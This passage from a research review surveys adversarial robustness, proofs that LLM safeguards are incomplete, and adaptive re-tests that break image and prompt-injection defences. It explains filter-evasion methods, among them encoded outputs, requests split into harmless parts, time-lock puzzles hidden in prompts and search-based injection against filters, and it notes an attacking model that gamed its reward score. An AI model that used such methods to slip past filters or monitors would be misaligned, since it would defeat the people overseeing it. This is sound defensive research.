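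Gibberish attacks are slow to compute because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* by altering the model's internal values during training instead of its input. These values can change by small amounts in any direction. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better than those trained by the HarmBench method, and training them took far less computation. But a model that resists every small internal change may still fail on a prompt that changes its internal values by more.

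Making models larger has not been enough to make them robust either. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger image models were more robust, but they contrast this with *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025). That paper found that, without adversarial training, larger language models were not consistently harder to attack. During adversarial training, larger models learned more from each adversarial example, but each example also took more computation.

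Howe's group also found that, for a model of any given size, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did by using it for adversarial training. The gap narrowed as models grew, so defenders might gain more than attackers with models much larger than those tested, though this is an extrapolation. The experiments mostly used classification tasks, such as recognising spam, in which right and wrong answers are clear.

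### More time to think

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI attacked two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long they reasoned. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had received no adversarial training for these tasks.

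This is the best evidence from language models that robustness can come with capability, since the same extra reasoning also makes the models better at mathematics and programming. Longer reasoning helped most when the correct behaviour was unambiguous, as when injected text was meant to change the answer to a sum, but it helped less when the rules left it debatable whether the model should comply with a request. The group also tried attacks on the reasoning itself, which tricked a model into thinking very little or wasting time on something useless.

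*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) repeated the test with smaller models whose parameters are public, and found the same benefit. It then questioned the result's assumption that only the final answer matters and the attacker never sees the reasoning. When the intermediate steps counted as output, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step was another chance to write something forbidden. Hiding the steps does not fully solve this, since some models use tools, such as a web search, while reasoning, and a harmful tool call takes effect before the final answer appears.

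The benefit of longer reasoning therefore depends on the threat model. Even where the success rate fell close to zero, the experiments tested only particular attacks with particular budgets. Longer reasoning makes those attacks require more resources, but nobody has shown that it eliminates them.

### Which prediction has done better

The strongest evidence that capability alone is not enough for robustness seems to come from Go, where a program far stronger than human players lost to a method that beginners could have beaten. On CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training brought clean accuracy close to 100% but left robust accuracy at zero. All the robustness in the leaderboard came from training designed to produce it, and artificial data helped so much because researchers combined it with that training.

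But the gap between average and worst-case performance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet has narrowed, though slowly and at great expense. On CIFAR-10, it was 43 percentage points for the network that Mądry's group trained in 2017 and 20 points for the 2024 record holder, and some of those 20 points are due to pictures that no longer match their labels. On ImageNet, the leading defence that Gleave and McLean mentioned in 2023 had a robust accuracy of 43% for changes of up to 4/255, and Huang and colleagues reached 56%.

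Gleave and McLean accept that greater capability can help. They note that training on large general datasets often makes image classifiers more robust, and that many failures look like plain incompetence. KataGo, for instance, is known to misjudge positions that require careful counting. They consider it plausible that a system with human-level general ability would be robust in a way that neither a narrow expert like KataGo nor a less capable general system is, but they say they are deeply uncertain about this.

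In 2023 they gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that researchers would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solved" they meant only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Attackers might still be able to steal some money through it or disrupt it for a while. They compare this with ordinary software, where most major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a stranger take control remotely, but most attackers can't find one. A system could meet that standard even if some attacks always exist, as long as they are difficult enough. Go programs and the injury classifier fall well short of it, because a person could defeat either of them without much time or equipment.

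## Whether a language model's safeguards can ever be complete

A language model's safeguards are complete if no prompt can get a forbidden output past them. Several papers claim to prove that some attack always exists, however good the safeguards are. If the proofs are correct, no fixed set of safeguards can be complete.

A filter that blocks every prompt is a complete safeguard because it has no jailbreaks, though it is as useless as a model that refuses every request. It is a good test for proofs that every safeguard has a jailbreak, since any valid proof must include a premise that this filter doesn't meet.

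### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem to AI safeguards. The argument concerns a checker, which is a program that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it, and a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts.

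1. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
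4. Only the number $n$ varies in this search program, and writing it down takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits when $n$ is a million. For large enough $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits.
5. If the search program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than $n$ bits would output that prompt, and the checker would have accepted a proof of something false. So the search never succeeds, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any blocked prompt.

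The unprovable statement is about how far anyone can compress a prompt. A very short program can output the letter "a" a million times, but a particular string of a million random letters almost certainly has no short program that outputs it. The proof shows that, beyond some size, no checker can establish that a blocked prompt is incompressible.

Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter can block a prompt without determining how compressible it is, and every prompt in the proof comes from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A filter that blocks everything meets all the premises, because it blocks infinitely many prompts and no checker can prove the large ones incompressible. No prompt evades it. A filter that blocks every prompt longer than 200 characters also meets the premises, and it enforces its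 rule without error.

Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check, namely that $x$ is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable. Proving that no checker could establish this would come much closer to the conclusion, but Vassilev's proof uses the statement about program length instead. Reinterpreting the blocked prompts as those the policy ought to block does not help either, because the search program would then have to recognise those prompts correctly, and a filter could use the same method.

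A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Its proof considers two cases. In the first, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify. In the second case, the proof has the same gap as before.

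Nobody seems to have published an objection to the argument or a defence of its last step. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that, whatever rules an AI system has, some prompt can make it break them. The trade press repeated the claim, for instance in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

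The claim may well be true of every useful filter now in use. Vassilev also argues for it informally, pointing out that people can hide an intention in endless ways, while a policy has only finitely many rules. But a single rule can cover infinitely many prompts. A limit on length, for example, excludes every prompt that is too long. The advice in NIST's announcement is sensible even without the theorem: search constantly for new jailbreaks, update the safeguards, prepare to recover quickly, and try to make an attack cost more than attackers can spend.

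### Behaviour that training only makes rare

Training may make a forbidden behaviour very unlikely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that some prompt can then bring it back. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with a small weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one:

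$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

A prompt $s$ changes the balance between them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the ill-behaved source is producing the text become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is about two in a billion, and that each sentence of the prompt is about 150 times as likely to come from the ill-behaved source as from the other. After four such sentences the odds are even, and after six they are about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the ill-behaved source.

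The theorem makes this precise with a score for behaviour that runs from $-1$ to $+1$. The ill-behaved source must have an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever prompt comes before. The two sources must also remain distinguishable. This means that, in text from the ill-behaved source, each further sentence adds on average at least $\beta$ to the logarithm of the ratio $P_-/P_+$. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and the number of sentences it needs is

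$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\Big)$$

With the same $\alpha$, $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the length is 5.2 sentences. Training that made the behaviour a million times rarer would raise it only to about 8, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. Generating 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence. That last result assumes the system always returns one of the replies, so it doesn't cover a filter that may reject all 100.

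The theorem places no limit on what the attacker may write, and it concerns a fixed model without a separate filter. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could protect such a model in theory, but at these values the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would rule out most uses of language models. The theorem does not apply to a model that gives the same refusal to every prompt, since its $\alpha$ is zero.

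The weakest premise is that the ill-behaved source stays bad after every prompt. This requires much more than the behaviour having some probability, and it already contains a good part of the conclusion. If a model has learned to refuse whenever a prompt starts to look hostile, there may be no source that both fits hostile text and continues to misbehave.

Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf's group used stand-ins. They compared Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with a copy they had retrained to be disagreeable. Across two behaviours, they estimated that $\beta$ was between 5 and 20 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ was between 18 and 30. In one test, the fitted values predicted that the model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that length. This is reasonable evidence that the mixture describes some behaviours of one older model.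 The group leave open how well it describes language models in general.

### Content in code and in pieces

Many systems also have a separate filter that checks the model's output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that such a filter can't enforce rules about meaning, because a user and a model can agree on a code. By their standard, a filter that forbids a text must also forbid every encoded version that the user might be able to decode.

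Suppose a model has only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and the policy forbids only D. There is a code in which A stands for D. If the filter checks only the output, it can't distinguish an A that means A from an A that means D, so by the requirement it must block A. It must block B and C for the same reason. The general proof pairs permitted outputs with forbidden ones in the same way, and shows that the only consistent policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

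The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the model can encode its answer in any way the user describes, that the user knows how to decode it, and that the filter judges the output alone. They acknowledged that the models of 2023 often made mistakes at such encoding, but expected models that can run programs to manage it. The last premise is the easiest to avoid in practice, because a developer can give the filter the prompt as well. Glukhov's group accept that the strict theorem doesn't cover filters that consider prompt and output together, but reply that the prompt may describe a procedure whose result nobody can predict without running it. A filter could refuse every prompt of that kind, but it would then refuse a lot of legitimate programming work.

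A second argument, which doesn't depend on a code, is that some forbidden texts consist of parts that are harmless separately. A filter that judges each exchange by itself can't connect them. The danger is limited because the user has to know how to put the parts together. Any text consists of letters, for example, but somebody who knows which letters to ask for already has the text. The risk is greatest when the parts are hard to produce but easy to assemble.

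Glukhov and colleagues show that a filter can't block all forbidden information even if it permits only two different replies, because each reply can carry one bit. This result is correct but is a poor guide to practical risk, since extracting a text of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 16,000 exchanges.

A provider could avoid these problems by accepting only pre-approved prompts and returning only pre-approved answers, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table. The provider would also have to check that no approved exchanges can be combined to produce something forbidden. With 1,000 approved exchanges, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three.

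### Filters that are cheaper than the model

A filter has to examine every prompt, so developers want it to use much less computation than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to show how this difference can make a filter fail. They assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, can't examine the model's internal workings while in use, and lets innocent prompts through with high probability. The last assumption rules out a filter that blocks everything.

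Their main tool is a time-lock puzzle. It locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up. In the version they use, the person who sets the puzzle multiplies two secret prime numbers to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and derives the key from

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Somebody who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$, take the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times. Cryptographers believe that there is no faster way, but nobody has proved it. The person who knows the primes has a shortcut. With primes 7 and 11, $n$ is 77. For $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings lead to the answer 16. The setter can instead replace the exponent, $2^{10}=1024$, by its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, which is 4, and compute $2^4=16$ at once. Real puzzles use enormous primes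 and a far larger $t$.

The construction encrypts a request as a puzzle and hides it in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices of wording, and the encrypted request takes the place of that randomness. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the result from an innocent prompt. The model runs for longer, so it solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

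The theorem shows that such a model exists, but nothing obvious in ordinary training would make a model search the wording of its prompts for puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which looked artificial to cryptographers have repeatedly turned into real attacks. In 2016, thieves stole over 60 million dollars by exploiting what had once looked like a theoretical edge case, a flaw in Ethereum contracts, which are programs that handle the digital currency of that name. The reply is most convincing when the filtered model comes from an untrusted supplier, as the bank's backdoored loan model did.

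If the model and the attacker share a secret, no filter with a feasible running time can detect the prompts, even if it runs for longer than the model. Ball's group prove that letting the filter reword prompts also fails if the hidden request uses a watermark (a concealed pattern in text) that survives every edit the filter is allowed to make.

They also consider filters that examine the model's answers. Such a filter is simple to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Filtering is harder when the harm appears only once somebody acts on the answer, as with a complicated business plan that has hidden consequences. They prove that even a filter slower than the model can fail in this case. But their proof defines harm by what a time-lock puzzle in the answer contains, so it shows that such failures are possible but gives no reason to think they are common.

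Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no outside filter that uses less compute than the model works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. A filter might still work for a particular model that its owner trained honestly. It might also succeed if it used as much compute as the model, or if it read the model's internal values, where a decoded request would have to appear at some point.

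### Checkers that refuse what they cannot approve

The broadest impossibility claims rest on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. If some programs do a certain thing, such as delete a file, and others never do, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it does. Glukhov and colleagues apply this to models that write code, since a filter would have to recognise every malicious program. They note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

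*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines Rice's theorem with Gödel's to argue that no procedure can approve every safe general AI system, never approve an unsafe one, and always finish in a feasible time. Limited memory doesn't remove the problem, because checking even one fixed finite system can take too long. For systems that rewrite themselves, no procedure can always tell whether the next change will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in any important way, can have a lasting safety certificate.

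That inference goes further than the theorems. Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A checker can approve the programs for which it has a proof and refuse all the others. It never approves an unsafe program, and it doesn't have to solve the undecidable cases. A system that rewrites itself could likewise make only the changes that a fixed checker has approved. Gumbau Mezquita counts such arrangements as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. This is fair, but the theorems don't determine how large the sacrifice has to be.

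In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) examines what a checker of this kind gives up. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. Watching a program run can reveal a violation but, however long it continues, cannot prove that none will ever occur.

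One example is a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved or refuted it. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so a careful gatekeeper has to refuse it for now.

Better rules can't eliminate such refusals. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rulebook's checking code. This program searches for an approval of itself and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. An approval would make the program unsafe, so the rulebook never gives one. The program therefore never performs the forbidden operation, which makes it safe even though the rulebook doesn't approve it.

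With a time limit, the gatekeeper can in principle decide every case by running the program for the whole period and seeing what happens. But Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend nearly the whole period on some programs. A faster gatekeeper has to refuse some safe programs or make mistakes.

Whether the refusals matter depends on which programs people need. Difficult cases were rare in Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, although random programs may not resemble useful ones. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to classify every program correctly, as long as it has a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. If the programs it must allow are simple, the list may be easy to write. For example, it could include only programs whose code can't call the forbidden operation. This would exclude the Goldbach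 program, but few users would need it.

The approach is much harder to apply to a language model's text. The gatekeeper's rule is exact, so a proof of compliance is at least possible. A rule such as "give no help to anyone building a weapon" has no exact definition, and a checker that refused every text it couldn't prove harmless would refuse nearly everything. Strict refusal therefore works better for a model's actions than for its text, for instance when a surrounding program controls which accounts the model may pay.

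### Usefulness and the effort of an attack

Safeguards can easily be complete if the system doesn't have to be useful. The valid results limit how far a system can be both at once. The result from Ball's group requires the filter to accept innocent prompts, and Pérez-Acle's limit applies only when the gatekeeper is supposed to approve every safe program. None of the results determines how much usefulness a developer must give up for a particular task. It may be almost nothing for a system that answers questions about train times, but it could be a great deal for a general assistant that writes code and discusses chemistry.

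The results also don't estimate how hard it is to find an attack on a given system. The formula from Wolf's group gives the length of a prompt, but even a short prompt can take a long time to find, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 words. Attackers can make the prompts in Ball's construction quickly, but those prompts work only on a model built to respond to them. The theorems don't distinguish between a safeguard that a hobbyist can break in ten minutes and one that a well-funded team needs a year to break, because both are incomplete.

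## Adversarial testing as a search for failures

Adversarial testing is used to find failures in a particular system, a task for which the theorems about safeguards are little help. Usually a person or a program tries an input, judges how close it came to causing a failure, and uses that judgment to choose the next input.

### One failure refutes a claim of robustness

A claim of robustness covers every allowed input. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, the claim is

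$$f(x+\delta)=y \quad\text{for every } \delta\in\mathcal{S}$$

A single $\delta$ that violates the equation refutes the claim, however the tester found it, and anyone can check it by running the model once. But if a search finds no such $\delta$, either there is none or the search missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry because an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

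*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a proposed defence to a theorem and the tests of it to a proof. Mathematicians can reject a proof because it has a gap, without showing that the theorem is false, but critics of a defence have usually had to produce a working attack. Zimmermann and colleagues think evaluators should start by assuming that a defence doesn't work.

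The asymmetry also explains why measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit. Let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if the model still gets test input $i$ right after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. If any attack succeeds on an input, the model isn't robust there. So on a set of $n$ test inputs,

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{a} s_{i,a} \;\leq\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_{i,a}$$

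The middle expression counts an input as safe only if it survives every attack the testers tried. The expression on the right is the accuracy under the single most successful attack, and it can be much higher. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 pictures, another fools it on 45, and 25 pictures are in both groups. The second attack alone leaves an accuracy of 55%. Together the attacks fool the model on 60 pictures, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the combined figure.

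In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) improved an attack and so lowered a defence's measured robustness. They trained image classifiers to resist changes of up to 4/255 and examined a defence that adds random noise to a network's parameters while it runs.

| Attack | Accuracy without the noise | Accuracy with the noise |
|---|---|---|
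| None | 78.12% | 82.02% |
| One step | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| Ten steps | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| Ten steps, each using an average of 25 gradients | – | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points of robustness against the ordinary ten-step attack. But the noise also makes each computed gradient unreliable, so the group had the attack average 25 gradients at each step. Accuracy then fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence. The averaging attack caused about 800 more failures in the same network than the ordinary attack, on a test set of 5,000 photographs.

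### Defences that hide the gradient

The noise had made the gradient a poor guide for the attack, but the adversarial examples still existed. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never affects the output, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But a change of 0.03 can still make a pixel round to a different tenth, and enough such changes can fool the network. The search by Biggio's group initially stalled for a similar reason.

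Athalye and colleagues found three causes of masking in published defences: steps like those in the rounding example, randomness, and chains of computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Developers often introduce these unintentionally. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wanted to make networks less linear, following the linear account of adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to about 8/255. Athalye's group reduced this to 30%, which is lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives without the encoding.

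The original results for thermometer encoding already contained a clue. Adversarial examples borrowed from a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, so an attacker without access to the defended network did better than one with full access. This is one of five signs of masking that Athalye's group list:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack that takes many small steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker could simply ignore the extra information.
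- An attacker who may change pictures without limit still fails on some of them.
- Random changes turn up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an even plainer case with a defence from a leading computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy rose to 100% when Carlini ran the developers' own attack on a sample of pictures. Carlini then changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

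By 2022, researchers commonly treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence does not hide its gradient, although Athalye's group had warned that the list might be incomplete. The noise defence that Popovic and colleagues examined shows none of the signs. The list can therefore expose some bad tests but may miss others.

### Re-tests of image defences

The strongest evidence on how often published tests miss failures comes from researchers who repeated the tests with adaptive attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial examples. The paper considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its developers trained it but has no copy of it.

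Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors worked much worse than their developers believed. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's adversarial digits, but the informed attacker beat it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to set up an attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

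Athalye and colleagues then re-tested the nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven hid the gradient, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. In one case, the developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible" and measured an accuracy of 32.8% under the attacks they tried. The re-test reduced this to zero. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, and the re-test did not contradict their claims. Athalye and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose the nine from a single conference, so critics picking out weak papers can't explain the result.

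By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also reported their own adaptive attack against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and defeated them all. The developers knew their defences best and had tried to break them, but still missed attacks that worked. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own careful work.

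*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this history and describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It names adversarial training as the exception.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that tests of language-model defences had become worse than tests of image defences were a decade earlier. Developers mostly used fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget and no adjustment to the defence. The group re-tested twelve defences of four kinds:

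- **Added instructions.** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt that is meant to keep the model on its proper task or stop it from complying with harmful requests.
- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to flag hostile text.
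- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

The group used four kinds of search. One followed gradients, which works poorly on text. Another trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attempts that came closer to success. A third kept a pool of attempts and had a language model rewrite the promising ones. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the group chose the methods it thought most likely to work.

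They tested most of the defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as email while reading material that contains an outsider's instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the rewriting search, which could make up to 800 attempts per case. The success rate is the share of test cases in which the outsider's instruction worked. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defence in place.

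| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
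| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of the cases. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it almost halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its resistance would survive if somebody adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms.

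The remaining defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%, but the search reached 96%. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case the group tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the re-test's attacks got past it and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as with no defence. The success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

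The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. Spotlighting helped against this attack, lowering the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this. They also left out defences that fix a model's plan of action before it reads any outside material, because most of the benchmark's attacks could not work against such defences.

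A success in the table means at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, so the rates don't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. In one competition scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of entries succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON would be useful against an attacker who can try only once, but it isn't robust against one who can keep trying.

### People compared with programs

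In a comparison by Nasr's group, human participants collectively outperformed an automated rewriting search at attacking language models. In 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search covered, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Researchers had expected a program to outperform any person, based on their experience with image attacks.

This comparison favours people, because hundreds of participants could each start from a different idea, while the search ran only once per scenario. It is fairer to compare the search with individuals. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was about as good as a strong individual competitor, but it couldn't replace a large group of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies continue to use human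 testers and tell them how the defences work.

Carlini gave a reason for the difference in his talk. There is a standard way to search for failures in image classifiers, and he claimed he could tell within two days whether a defence works. Testers of language models have no equivalent, since harm has no exact definition and words can't change by tiny amounts. Carlini doubted that anyone in the world knew how to test a language-model defence properly. A defence for text may be easier to build, because an attacker has far fewer ways to change a prompt than a picture, but it may still be harder to check.

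### Faulty automatic graders

An apparent failure refutes a claim only if it is real. The models that grade replies can be fooled, and an automated search may learn to raise its score without causing any real failure.

This happened to Nasr's group while they were attacking StruQ. An attack succeeded if it made the model produce a particular phrase, and its score depended on how likely the model was to produce it. The attacking model learned that repeating a string many times raised the score. Language models tend to continue repetition, so the high scores didn't show whether the defence worked, and the group checked every attack by hand before counting it. In the competition, a program checked whether the model had carried out the outsider's task. These checks sometimes failed too, and human judges had to decide appeals.

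Grading mistakes can also hide failures. If a grader overlooks some harmful replies, the tester counts successful attacks as failed ones, and the search loses feedback that would have led it to more successful attacks. People can recheck a short list of reported successes fairly easily, but checking every attack reported as failed would mean reading thousands of replies, so these mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

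### Planting a known weakness

Laboratories check a test for a disease by running it on a sample that is known to contain the disease. If the result is negative, the test is faulty. Scientists call such a sample a positive control. Zimmermann and colleagues designed one for attacks on image classifiers:

1. Take a test picture and the defended network, but remove the network's last layer, which turns its internal values into an answer.
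2. Make many copies of the picture with random changes well inside the allowed limit, and at least one copy with a change exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer that answers "0" for the first group and "1" for the copy at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the unchanged picture. The network answers "0" there, so the copy at the limit is an adversarial example that must exist.
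5. Repeat this for many pictures and record how often the attack finds an adversarial example.

The network's other layers stay the same, so anything in them that obstructs the attack still obstructs it. An attack that misses the planted examples can't be trusted when it finds nothing in the original network. The group also ran a purely random search on each altered network. If random changes do nearly as well as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find and the control is uninformative.

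Zimmermann's group applied the control to the original tests of thirteen published defences, requiring each attack to find the planted examples at least 95% of the time. Eleven of the tests failed, including those of two defences that had not been broken before. The first of these two had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The testing code had a fault that let parts of the network change during the attack. With the fault repaired and more steps allowed, the attack found all the planted examples, and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. The second defence was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its developers had used an attack that did not account for the detector, and a better attack reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

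Two faulty tests passed the control. One treated the network's own answer as correct, so when the network was wrong about a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The control could not reveal this because the altered networks always start with the right answer. In the other test, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random changes found more than 75% of them.

Four later attacks also failed the control, even though they had badly damaged the defences they were aimed at. The failures they found are still real, and their low scores on the control suggest only that a stronger attack would find more. An attack must pass the control for a clean result to be convincing, but passing is far from sufficient, because a network's real weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted ones. The method also depends on the design of the network, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect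 developers of unusual defences to build their own controls.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the defence because they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Developers might object that no real attacker has these advantages, but computer security has long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has ample resources, so that a good result reflects the defence itself. A defence can still depend on hard computations, as good encryption does, if breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. One that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection. Athalye's group had made the same point about images, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

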